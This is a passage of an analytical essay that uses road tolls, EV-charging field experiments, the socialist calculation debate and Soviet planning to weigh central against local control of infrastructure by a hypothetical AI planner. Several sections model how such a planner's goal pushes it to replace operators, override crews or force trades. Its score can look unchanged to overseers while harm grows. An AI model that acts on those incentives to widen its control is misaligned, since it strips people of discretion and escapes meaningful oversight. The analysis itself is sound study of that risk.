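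In the two-road example, suppose the planner expects the wide road to take an hour, but roadworks raise that to 1.2 hours. The best share of drivers on the narrow road is now 60%. If the planner has fixed the share at 50%, that share is ten points too low. With a toll of 1/2 instead, drivers respond to the roadworks and 70% take the narrow road, which is ten points too high. The average journey takes 0.85 hours in both cases, compared with a best possible 0.84.

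If congestion is steeper, the two methods no longer tie, and command does better. When the narrow road's travel time rises with the fourth power of its traffic, a small surprise of this kind causes an error about four times as large under the toll as under the command. This agrees with the rule in Weitzman (2019), *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, that a price is better when marginal benefits change more slowly than marginal costs, and a quantity is better when they change faster. Grid equipment that overloads above a fixed limit is an extreme case of steep congestion, so the argument for command is stronger there than on most roads.

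*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a field experiment in Alberta. The researchers randomly divided the owners of 202 electric cars into three groups. One group earned a reward for charging at off-peak hours. Another earned the same reward at any hour but let software schedule its charging, and the third was a control group. The researchers then modelled what would happen if ten cars from the same group shared a neighbourhood transformer.

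The off-peak reward moved charging out of the evening peak, as intended, but also led many cars to charge at the same time, which caused more than twice as many transformer overloads as occurred in the peak period before the experiment. Central scheduling reduced overloads at peak hours without adding any at other times. Active users overrode it less than 1% of the time, although 20 of its 70 cars left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the off-peak group. Software problems explain some of those exits.

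The price that did worse was crude. A price that reflected the load on each transformer would have to vary by household as well as by hour, and the researchers expect customers and regulators to resist that. Simple prices can still work well for simpler goals. In *Show Me the Money! A Field Experiment on Electric Vehicle Charge Timing* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025), payments cut charging at peak hours by 49%.

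People may also not want to spend time responding to prices. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) followed about 1,000 Canadian households for 17 months and offered them small rewards for using less electricity during three-hour events. Consumption fell by 26.3% in households where the utility automatically turned down the heating, hot water or car charging. It fell by 4.8% in households that had the same equipment but had to act themselves, and by 5.3% in households without the equipment. Roughly doubling the rewards made no significant difference.

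These households could cancel the utility's action by pressing a button, and the Alberta drivers could press "Charge Now". Both experiments therefore support central scheduling with a local veto. They provide little evidence on whether removing the veto would have improved the results, though it probably would not have helped much in Alberta, because so few drivers there used it.

Weitzman also writes that companies almost never run their operations by setting internal prices and letting divisions maximize profit. He adds that Ford and General Motors tried this in a limited way and gave it up. If he is right, an AI planner installed in a utility will probably inherit tools for giving orders but few for setting prices.

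### Putting a price on being commanded

Now suppose the planner can't charge tolls and can only command drivers. Without commands, everyone takes the narrow road, so the planner needs to command only the drivers it sends to the wide one. If it commands a share s of drivers, the average journey takes 1 − s + s² hours. The first commands save the most time, and raising the share from 40% to 50% shortens the average journey only from 45.6 minutes to 45.

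Let w be the value of each driver's freedom to choose, measured in hours of driving. If the planner's objective includes the loss of this freedom, it minimizes 1 − s + s² + ws. The best share to command is then (1 − w)/2, which falls to zero when w reaches 1. A planner ordered to minimize journey times treats w as zero, so it commands half of the drivers however much they value their freedom. In the table, average cost includes travel time and lost choice.

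| Value of choice, w | Share commanded if the mandate counts w | Average cost if it counts w | Average cost if it omits w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Leaving w out does little harm when w is small. At w = 0.5, the omission cancels the whole benefit of central control, and above 0.5 the town would be better off without the planner. The planner's own score is 0.75 in every row, so an operator who monitored only journey times would see no difference between these cases.

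People seem to place some value on control. *If you build it, they may not come* (Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson, 2026) reports an experiment with 12,174 households with electric cars in San Mateo County, California. Among households offered an app that would manage their charging, only 1.0% enrolled without a monthly payment, and 4.6% enrolled for $40 a month, about 15% of a typical electricity bill. Even those who enrolled rarely switched the feature on. The paper interprets these results as a strong preference for control over charging, or at best indifference to giving it up.

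These figures do not directly give a value for w, because some households may simply have ignored the email. But they suggest that the Alberta volunteers, who had answered advertisements for a smart-charging trial, were unusually willing to let a utility schedule their cars' charging. The owners of a town utility might value their authority more or less than a driver values control over a charging schedule, and outage figures do not measure how much they value it.

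### A reliability goal with no ceiling

In the road example, even a planner with w set to zero stops after directing half of the drivers, because directing more would make journeys longer, but some reliability goals have no such stopping point.

Suppose 100 local operators must each follow a safety procedure, and the planner wants to maximize the probability that all of them do. If each operator complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose the planner can replace operators with automatic controls that never fail. Replacing the first operator raises the probability from 36.6% to 37.0%, while replacing the last raises it from 99% to 100%. Each replacement adds more than the one before, so the planner's reason to remove local discretion grows stronger as fewer operators have it.

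This also changes the effect of a penalty for taking control. In the road example, raising w gradually reduces the share of drivers under command. Here, the best plan always replaces either all 100 operators or none. The plan switches between the two at a penalty of about 0.63 percentage points of reliability per operator, so a small error in setting the penalty could change whether all 100 are replaced.

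Capping the goal helps here too, though how much discretion remains depends on the target. A target of 60% would leave 50 operators in place, and one of 95% would leave five.

Replacing people looks like the obvious answer only when the planner has no other way to improve reliability. If better training raised each operator's reliability from 99% to 99.9%, all 100 would comply about 90% of the time. If engineers redesigned the network to withstand up to three lapses, the existing operators would keep it safe about 98% of the time, even at 99% reliability.

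The goal also favours a single controller in a way that its author may not intend. Suppose the automatic control runs all 100 sites at once and fails on 1% of nights, as often as a person running one site. Either arrangement averages one lapse per night, but the planner's score rises from 37% to 99% under automatic control because the goal counts one lapse and 100 simultaneous lapses as the same failure. On a grid, 100 lapses at once could be a blackout, while a single lapse might be only a local fault.

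### Why a wider mandate finds more to control

A planner responsible for one system has no reason to count that system's effects on others. Each system added to the mandate adds possible spillovers between it and every system already there. Going from five systems to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to 45.

Many pairs of infrastructure systems will hardly affect each other. A ferry timetable, for example, probably has little to do with a water main. But in the Alberta experiment, a change that helped one part of the electricity system harmed another. Off-peak rewards reduced the evening peak, which helps keep down the cost of generation, but they overloaded neighbourhood transformers. The rewards would have counted as a success under a goal that covered only generation, while a planner whose goal also covered the local wires would have had a reason to look for something better. If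 it could not set a separate price for each household, its best option might have been to schedule the cars' charging itself.

One sound argument for giving a planner a broad objective is that a planner with a narrow one can improve its own figures by shifting problems onto other systems. But every spillover included in the objective also gives the planner a possible reason to override the local decision that causes it. An organization could limit that risk by having the planner count effects on ten systems but only publish forecasts and propose prices. The planner would still have to estimate the spillovers, and much of the knowledge this requires is scattered among the people who run the ten systems.

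## The knowledge problem and what AI changes about it

Any central planner faces what economists call the knowledge problem: the facts needed to allocate resources well are scattered, often unspoken, and out of date before the planner can use them. If the problem is severe, step 3 of the argument fails, because a planner with full control would still not know enough to use that control well. The idea comes from a dispute about socialism that began in 1920.

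### From Mises to Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) asked how a state that owned every mine, factory and railway would decide what to build. Such a state never buys or sells capital goods, so these goods have no market prices. Even if its planners knew exactly which consumer goods people wanted most, they would have to guess whether a new railway was worth building. The railway would use up labour, iron, coal and machines to save other resources, and without prices the planners could not add these up in a common unit. They would face the same problem in choosing between using a watercourse to generate electricity and extending a coal mine.

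Mises exempted the public utilities of his day from his argument because he thought a city could run them rationally using prices from the surrounding market economy. An AI planner for a power grid in 2026 is in the same position, since it can look up the prices of copper, transformers and labour. His argument therefore has little force against a broad mandate over one network. It would have more force if the mandate grew to cover so much of the economy that the planner's orders replaced the markets that supply its prices.

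In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a socialist state could find useful prices without private owners. In Lange's *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), a central board announces a price for each input, and managers take these prices as given and choose the cheapest way to produce. The board then raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything in surplus, until supply matches demand. Managers' responses guide these adjustments, so the board can find the right prices by trial and error instead of solving thousands of equations. The board controls prices, as with a road toll, while managers still decide how to produce.

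In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has all the facts needed to find the best plan, though he accepted that with all the facts, finding it would be a matter of pure logic. He was thinking less of scientific knowledge than of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is half idle, or what surplus stock could cover an interruption in supply. He argued that statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central board, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what should be done.

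The person on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices conveyed this remarkably efficiently. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek allowed that others could make decisions using a person's local knowledge if that person actively cooperated. This leaves room for a good deal of central control. California's grid operator, for example, coordinates when power stations close for repair, but it starts from requests by the owners, who know the condition of their machines.

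In a 1967 essay, Lange returned to the debate and argued that an electronic computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from the pre-electronic age. He conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer. But he took the numbers in the equations as given, and Hayek had objected that nobody has those numbers.

### Five obstacles

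The knowledge problem includes at least five obstacles, and faster computers help much more with some than with others.

| Obstacle | Example on a grid | Does more computing power remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a plan | Choosing among millions of combinations of switch settings | Largely |
| Collecting data | A transformer has no temperature sensor | No, someone has to install the sensor |
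| Unspoken knowledge | A crew chief can hear that a pump is about to fail | Only if software can learn it from recordings or from what the crew does |
| False reporting | A utility exaggerates storm damage to get repair crews sooner | No, though it can help to catch some lies |
| Discovery | Nobody knows whether customers would accept a new tariff | No, though it can suggest what to try and help to read the results |

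Lange's reply covers only the first row. A modern planner can learn unspoken knowledge better than his computer could, which is the main thing AI adds to the old debate.

Discovery differs from data collection because the fact does not exist until someone tries something. The researchers in San Mateo County could learn how many electric-car owners would accept managed charging for $40 a month only by making the offer. Mises observed that public enterprises adopted technical improvements because private firms had already tried them or because suppliers pressed for them. A central planner can also run trials, and could test forty ways of trimming trees in forty districts. But forty independent utilities would try some methods that the planner would have rejected, and occasionally one of those would be the best.

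### Why people may not tell the planner the truth

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up Hayek's challenge mathematically, treating markets and planning boards as systems for exchanging messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) explains that participants in his framework send messages to each other or to a centre, and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added the idea of incentive compatibility. A plan is incentive compatible if each person does best by reporting honestly and following instructions when everyone else does so.

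Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with one object, one seller and one buyer. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller, and $20 or $100 to the buyer. The four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. Trade would benefit both sides unless the object is worth $80 to the seller and $20 to the buyer.

Suppose a mediator asks the buyer and seller for their values and sets the price halfway between them. A seller with a value of $0 who reports it honestly gets $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, for an average of $30. The seller does better by falsely claiming a value of $80, because although half of the buyers will refuse, the other half will pay $90, for an average of $45.

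The mediator has to give up some good trades to make honesty worthwhile. In the best plan, the mediator adjusts the prices and also cancels one in six sales when only one side has reported being eager to trade. This loses one in nine beneficial trades. Unlimited computing power would not recover them, because the mediator has to give them up to get honest answers.

False reporting is a problem in markets too. The Academy notes that no mechanism with voluntary participation can guarantee that people trade exactly when both sides would benefit. Myerson also describes the revelation principle, which holds that a trustworthy central mediator could reproduce any result that rational people would reach under any other set of rules. False reporting therefore limits every kind of institution and is not, by itself, an argument for local control.

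People have reason to hide what they know if they cannot trust the mediator. A utility that admits to having a spare transformer may lose it, and one that reports how quickly it can make repairs may get a tighter deadline next year. Managers in the Soviet Union hid spare capacity for this reason. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, found a further limit for economies that cannot be split into groups with no potential conflicts between them. If the rules make honesty each participant's best choice whatever others do, and small changes in reports never make the outcome jump, the results will typically fall short of the best allocation. Utilities that share lines and repair crews are likely to have such conflicts.

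The planner can also gain from taking away people's right to refuse a trade. In Myerson's example, suppose the mediator can force a buyer who values the object at $20 to pay $25 for it, and can impose a matching $5 loss on a seller who values it at $80. Buyers and sellers then have reason to report their values honestly without any sales being cancelled, and every beneficial trade takes place. A planner that counts only completed trades would prefer to have this power because it does not know people's values. The power to force trades can partly substitute for that knowledge, so a planner's ignorance can be a reason to seek control as well as a reason to leave decisions to others.

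### A headquarters and two managers

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI changes the case for central control. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who each work with one asset. In the paper's examples the managers might run cafés in a chain, but they could also run two towns' electricity networks.

Headquarters and two managers first settle who owns the assets. Each then makes an investment that no contract can fully specify, such as a manager's effort to learn local conditions. Finally, they produce something together and divide the proceeds. Each party's share is its Shapley value, the average of what it would add across all the orders in which the three could join. In half of these orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what they could earn alone, because the managers cannot cooperate without headquarters.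 A manager who owns the local network can earn something alone, and so has more reason to invest.

Two numbers describe the technology:

- The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, is how many times more an investment yields when both assets are run together instead of one alone.
- The autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the investment's yield that a manager with their own asset keeps when working without headquarters.

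Let v be what a manager's extra investment yields when the manager works with headquarters and one asset. Ownership affects only part of the manager's incentive to invest. Under central ownership, that part is λv/6. Under local ownership, it is v/6 + αv/2. The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the assets. If the condition holds, all three parties therefore invest more under central ownership. This raises the total surplus, because each party keeps only part of what its investment earns and so tends to invest too little.

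With λ = 2, the condition holds at α = 0.2, where the right-hand side is 1.6, and fails at α = 0.5, where it is 2.5. When it fails, managers would invest less under central ownership but headquarters would still invest more. Either effect could be larger, so a failure does not prove that local ownership is better. In a simple version with λ = 2 and α = 0.5, returns are constant, costs rise with the square of investment, and headquarters' investment earns nothing without a manager. Central ownership then gives 2% to 3% more surplus if headquarters' investment is as productive as a manager's, and 2% to 3% less if it is half as productive.

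Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider a headquarters that can process only K of N local assets. For similar managers, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With forty utilities, λ = 2 and α = 0.2, headquarters would have to process at least 25 of them to meet the condition. More computing power raises K, so it can make central control preferable even if nothing else changes.

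### When knowledge cannot move

The result reverses if each network is useless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. Suppose headquarters owns both networks but has the cooperation of only one manager. It cannot use the other network without the manager who understands it, so the multiplier λ drops out of the comparison. Headquarters then has the same incentive to invest under either arrangement, while managers who own their networks still have the extra αv/2. Local ownership is therefore better for any α above zero, however large the gains from coordination.

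Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument, but Hayek worried that a board without local knowledge would give bad orders, and their model leaves out that risk. In the model, all three parties cooperate in the end whoever owns the assets, and ownership affects only how much they invest beforehand. The model therefore probably understates the harm of giving control to a badly informed planner.

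If AI lets headquarters copy what the managers know, the earlier condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this can happen. Software can digitize paper archives and operating records. It can observe how experts work, or analyse what they say, to learn skills that people cannot explain. And it can find patterns that no person could have noticed, as it does in fraud detection. They point out that Walmart's headquarters can now use detailed sales data to learn things that only a local shopkeeper once knew.

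Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss two limits. Models trained on past cases do worse in rare situations, where people often still have an advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this limit to shrink as AI improves, but it matters on a grid because a few unusual storms can cause a large share of a year's outages. Signals also take time to travel, so local controllers will keep some decisions that have to happen within milliseconds. This limit depends on physics, although the owner of a local controller can still set its rules from far away.

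Copying knowledge once does not guarantee a supply of new knowledge. A crew has less reason to keep learning if it expects headquarters to absorb what it learns and then make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention weaker incentives to invest in skills as a wider social harm of centralization. On a grid, these weaker incentives could also leave the planner relying on knowledge that has gone out of date since the software collected it.

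### Early evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their clearest example of managers losing freedom is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used an expert system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock.

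In American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Across the private sector, the corresponding share has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies which find that firms investing more in information technology tend to grow larger.

This is only indirect evidence about AI planners. Market shares show how sales are divided between firms, not who makes decisions inside them, and mergers can raise concentration whatever software the firms use. The Mrs. Fields case does show managers losing discretion, but it is one company, and the researchers who studied it were free to pick a case that fitted the pattern. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. One of their few examples with a modern language model is an experiment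 in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small shop, which lost money.

The examples make it plausible that people will carry out the centralization themselves. Mrs. Fields' leaders gave the company's software authority over shop managers because they expected this to improve results. The software had no goal of gaining that authority.

### Knowledge can also travel outwards

AI can copy the knowledge held at headquarters as well as it can copy a local manager's. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, points out that the central office of a café chain often has the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as how to market a brand or manage suppliers, while much of what the local café does is already in the franchise manual. A café owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand and manage stock without the chain.

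In the model, this raises α. With λ = 2, the condition for central ownership fails once α reaches 1/3, so an AI system that raises a manager's autonomy from 0.2 to 0.5 would remove this case for centralization. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can have this effect, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where assets depend heavily on each other.

Goldfarb adds that AI may spread quickly to many users, as personal computers and the internet did, and that coordination does not always require central decisions. Online marketplaces provide logistics and payments to millions of sellers, who still run their own businesses. He also doubts that a model of a single firm can support sweeping conclusions about command economies.

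His reply is more convincing for cafés than for a power grid. AI could let a town utility carry out studies that once needed a large engineering department. But it would not reduce the physical coupling that makes λ large, so a failed line in that town could still overload a neighbour's. The town would gain more autonomy if it also installed batteries and could disconnect from the grid in an emergency.

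Other economists think AI does not solve the original problem. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) trace the debate over the century since Mises and argue that it is still relevant. On Mises's reasoning, prices exist only because people trade things they own. A model could learn from a century of past prices, but if its orders replaced the trading, there would be no new prices to show how conditions had changed.

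The people the planner governs will also have AI. If factories and battery owners use it to decide when to buy and sell power, their behaviour will become harder to predict even as the planner gets better at prediction. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this kind of race, in which some machines create new contingencies as fast as others learn to handle them. This seems a more serious problem for a grid planner than the loss of prices, because markets will still price equipment such as transformers, but a million batteries may react to each of the planner's decisions.

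### When control looks better than it is

Central control could work badly and still look attractive to a planner. Suppose 100 local crews can each do one of two maintenance jobs tonight. According to the planner's records, job A will prevent ten hours of outages and job B will prevent eight. The planner would choose A everywhere, but 40 crews choose B, so the planner calculates that taking control would prevent another 80 hours of outages.

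Now suppose that 20 of those 40 crews have a good reason to choose B. They have already patched the fault that job A would fix, but nobody recorded the patch, so job A would prevent only three hours of outages in their districts. The other 20 choose B out of habit. If the planner took control, it would prevent two more hours of outages in each district where the crew acts from habit, but five fewer in each district with a patch. The planner expects to save 80 hours, but total outages would rise by 60 hours.

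The planner picks whatever its records rank highest, so by those records its choice always looks at least as good as the crew's. When a crew chooses differently because of something the records leave out, its choice looks like a mistake. The planner would discover its error if it took control in some districts and compared their outages with those of similar districts where crews still decided. If it took over everywhere at once, it would have only past years and its own forecasts for comparison.

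The knowledge problem therefore restrains a planner only as far as the planner recognizes it. If the planner knew that half of the crews that disagreed with it had a good reason, it would expect to lose an average of 1.5 hours per crew it overruled, and would leave them alone. Overconfidence is not inevitable, since a capable AI planner might well learn this from experience. A planner that reliably knew the limits of its records would be one of the better defences against needless centralization.

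But such a planner would also see that if the crews reported every patch, it could choose B in those 20 districts and A in the other 80. Taking control would then actually save 40 hours. So the planner's ignorance gives it reason to leave decisions with the crews for now, but also to collect what they know.

### Making a network readable

Facts are easier to collect when the things they describe are alike. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify what they govern to make it "legible", or readable from the centre. They imposed permanent surnames, uniform weights and measures, and standard maps of landholding, because officials could not tax or conscript people while each place followed its own customs.

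Scott's best-known example is German scientific forestry. Officials in the late eighteenth century wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, so they devised tables based on a standard tree. Foresters then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species of the same age, which suited the tables better. The first planting grew well. Later ones often did worse, because the foresters had removed undergrowth, deadwood and other species that kept the soil and the forest healthy but did not appear in the tables.

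The officials simplified their description of the forest, then changed the forest to match it. A grid planner could do much the same through a series of reasonable recommendations. Suppose forty utilities differ in their switchgear, equipment names and repair records. The planner's forecasts would improve if they all installed the same sensors, adopted one set of procedures and retired any equipment the model handled poorly. Crews' knowledge of the old equipment would then lose its value, and the planner would have a stronger case for making the decisions itself.

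Standardization also has benefits unrelated to central control. Utilities with the same equipment can lend each other parts and crews after a storm, and regulators can compare their performance. Common records also make it easier for outsiders to check what an AI system has done. Who gains control from these records depends partly on who can read them. If only the planner has the data and can run models on it, each new sensor widens its advantage over local operators, but more parties can challenge its decisions if every utility and regulator has the same data and can run its own models.

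Someone who compares local and central control after such a programme may find that the centre performs better. That would not show that the centre was better at the start, because by then the utilities would have lost the equipment they knew how to run, and any crews that had not retired would be working from the planner's manual.

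## The record of Soviet central planning

The Soviet Union tried to run an economy from the centre while economists were still debating whether this could work. By the mid-1930s the state owned almost all of industry and allocated materials, labour and money by administrative order. Its planning agency, Gosplan, operated from 1921 to 1991. For most of that time Western economists had to rely on official statistics and published decrees. When the archives opened in the 1990s, historians could also read the secret plans and letters behind these. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what historians found about the years before Stalin's death in 1953.

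### Balancing steel and coal

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a list in physical units of where a product would come from and where it would go. If factories, builders and railways needed more steel than the mills would make, planners had to raise output or cut someone's share, because the price of steel would not rise to make users economize.

Suppose an economy has to balance the supply and use of two goods, steel and coal. Making a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and the mines wear out a tonne of steel for every ten tonnes of coal they dig. Then a furnace breaks down, and the mills can make 90 tonnes of steel instead of 100.

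| Tonnes | Original plan | Every user cut by 10% | Mines and machine factories protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel made | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Steel for coal mines | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Steel for machine factories | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Steel for railways | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| Coal mined | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| Coal for steel mills | 100 | 90 | 100 (10 to stock) |
| Coal for power stations | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| Coal for households | 40 | 36 | 40 |

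An equal cut takes steel from the mines, which then dig 10% less coal. If planners spread that loss equally too, the mills have only enough coal to make 90 tonnes of steel, so they can't return to 100 even after engineers repair the furnace. Protecting the mines avoids this, but if planners also protect the machine factories, the railways lose a third of their steel and may carry less coal next year. Making more steel elsewhere requires more coal, and digging that coal uses up steel, so the mills have to make 11.1 more tonnes to give users 10 more.

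As a rule of thumb, Stalin's circle protected heavy industry and the military from shortages. Consumers and low-priority industries bore much of the shortfall.

### Plans that stayed in draft

*Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) reconstructs how officials made an annual plan. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, set a few overall figures, such as the investment budget, grain collections and the total output of heavy industry. Gosplan turned these into draft targets for each ministry. The ministries divided their targets among branch administrations, which divided them among enterprises, with bargaining at every level. The ministry of heavy industry scheduled 13 phases of this work for the 1934 plan and 19 for the 1939 plan. Factories then had to find suppliers and negotiate contracts within the limits of the supply plan.

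Gosplan had far less power than Western textbooks once assumed. In the early 1930s its most comprehensive balances covered only thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. In 1929 Stalin made clear that he did not want balances that restricted his freedom of action, and a purge removed specialists who argued for realistic targets. The agency then protected itself by doing as little as possible, and refused to specify which customer should get which product. Supply officials often had to guess. One said "we do this on the basis of feel" and explained that his office would give one branch 100 units and another 90, then swap the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

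Researchers searching the ministries' archives have found only one finalized annual plan, for light industry in 1939. Officials marked the others "draft" or "preliminary", which let almost any superior change them. In early 1933, for example, the Politburo rejected a plan for distributing vehicles that its own transport committee had approved. Soviet control was therefore centralized even though there was not much of a plan, because someone higher up could settle any question.

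### Padded requests and hidden capacity

Factory managers had the local facts that Hayek thought a central board would lack, but they also had good reasons to misreport them. The minister of heavy industry once asked how his enterprises could meet their production targets in full with 50% of the supplies they had requested. An official replied that they had produced 102% of plan with 40% of the requested supplies, and that the figures for the year before were almost the same. When the first vehicles came off Soviet assembly lines, their manufacturer asked to keep the entire year's output for itself.

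Officials learned to cut padded requests for supplies, so even honest managers had to pad theirs. If the supply office halves every request, a factory that needs 100 tonnes has to ask for 200. Ministries also gave themselves slack by proposing modest targets to Gosplan while quietly setting tougher ones for their own enterprises.

Managers also had to consider next year's target. Planners commonly set it by adding something to the factory's latest output, a practice economists call the ratchet. Suppose a manager earns 10 points for meeting a target of 100 and one more for each unit above it, and next year's target will equal this year's output. The factory can normally make only 104, but a lucky delivery would let it make 110 this year. Making 110 earns 20 points now and nothing next year, when the factory misses its target. Stopping at 104 earns 14 points now and 10 next year, so the manager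 does better by leaving capacity unused.

Economists have disagreed about how often this happened. David Granick argued in 1980 that Soviet statistics showed no ratchet. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies that his sources do show one, and that East German planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues find that managers hold back only under certain conditions. For instance, the manager in the example above would make all 110 units if they expected to change jobs within the year.

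The ratchet also affected requests for supplies. Suppliers met 15% of orders for vehicles when distribution began in 1932 and almost 90% by early 1937. Gregory and Harrison find that greater production does not fully explain this rise. Users had come to expect roughly what they received the year before, and asked for no more. Because the initial allocation had been essentially random, meeting most orders did not mean that vehicles went where they were most useful.

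### More figures and more inspectors

Leaders responded by demanding more figures and assigning more people to check them. An enterprise usually received a few output targets partway through the plan period and worked out its cost and productivity figures afterwards for the reports, although textbooks described a single plan with targets for output, inputs, finance, technology and labour. Extra indicators also gave managers another way to succeed. Because factories made too many different products to add up in tonnes, officials set targets in rubles, and managers raised their prices. In 1934 the managers of one aircraft factory were reprimanded for poor-quality work and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan.

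Stalin's best idea for getting honest information was to separate reporting on the economy from responsibility for its results. Gosplan was not responsible for those results, so it had less reason than the ministries to lie about them. He also gave the secret police and party inspectors overlapping duties. But producers still supplied most of the information, and the inspectors could audit only occasionally.

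Punishment did not solve the problem either. A law of June 1940 made it a crime to be absent from work for twenty minutes without permission, and made managers criminally liable if they failed to report it. In 1947, nearly a third of a million workers in eight ministries left their jobs illegally, and the courts convicted fewer than 55,000. Managers and workers covered for one another, which took effort away from production.

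The worst failure was in agriculture. After the state forced peasants onto collective farms, Moscow made many of the decisions they had once made themselves. Like the foresters Scott describes, officials managed what they could measure, which was the area sown and the state's share of the harvest. The sown area grew but yields collapsed. Bad weather, planning errors and excessive grain collections then led to the famine of 1932–33, which killed between 5.5 and 6.5 million people.

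Central control achieved some of what Soviet leaders wanted. Soviet output doubled between 1928 and 1937, and investment quadrupled because the state held down consumption. The country later built nuclear and aerospace industries. Gregory and Harrison conclude that the system did better in some respects than those who thought planning infeasible would have predicted. It did best where leaders focused mostly on a few military priorities and could see from foreign progress what was worth building.

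### Kantorovich's prices

In 1939 the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a method, now known as linear programming, for finding the best plan when several scarce inputs limit production. Suppose a region has 100 tonnes of steel and 70 weeks of skilled labour. A transformer takes two tonnes of steel, a pump takes one, and each takes one week of labour. Planners value a transformer at 5 points and a pump at 3. The best plan is to make 30 transformers and 40 pumps, for 270 points.

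With one more tonne of steel, the region could make 31 transformers and 39 pumps, for 272 points instead of 270, so the extra tonne is worth 2 points. By the same method, an extra week of labour is worth 1 point. These values are called shadow prices. At these prices, the region's steel and labour are together worth 270 points, the same as its output. *Mathematics and Economics of Leonid Kantorovich* (2011) explains that every optimal plan of this kind has a matching set of prices.

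A centre that announces shadow prices can leave some decisions to others. If a tonne of steel is valued at 2 points and a week of labour at 1, a foreman who can save a tonne of steel by using an extra week of labour can make the change without asking Moscow. Lange's board would have had to find such prices by trial and error, whereas Kantorovich could calculate them if the factories' data were right.

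The prices cannot fully replace the plan. At these prices, a transformer is worth 5 points and a pump 3, and each uses inputs worth the same amount as the finished product. Managers following prices alone would have no reason to choose 30 transformers and 40 pumps over another mix, so someone still has to coordinate the quantities.

Kantorovich's method met fierce ideological resistance. Marxist doctrine derived value from labour, but his method gave a material such as steel a shadow price because it was scarce. He called these prices "objectively determined valuations". *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007) says that he avoided the word "prices" for fear of ideological attack, and that Marxists had no defence against the word "objectively". His early work remained little known for nearly two decades. But around 1959 officials asked him to study taxi fares, and he had 15 to 20 mathematicians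 analyse the data and make recommendations within a week.

*Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) points out that applying the method to the whole economy would have required deep reform of planning itself. Using it this way would also have limited officials' freedom to revise plans at will, because factory managers could have responded with calculations showing that a revision was wasteful.

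### Glushkov's network

The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov wanted to keep central planning and give it better information. In 1962 he proposed a national network, later known by its Russian initials, OGAS. It would have used existing telephone lines to link a computer centre in Moscow to as many as 200 centres in other cities and 20,000 terminals in factories and other workplaces. Any terminal could have contacted any other, so factories could have dealt with each other as well as with Moscow. Glushkov also hoped that electronic payments would eventually replace money. He estimated that if planners went on using paper, their bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

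He estimated the cost at 100 billion rubles at least and promised a fivefold return over fifteen years. According to e-flux's *The Great Accelerator*, the cost was more than that of the Soviet space and atomic industries combined. In 1965 the leadership instead adopted a liberalization plan by the economist Yevsey Liberman, who said it would cost only the paper it was printed on.

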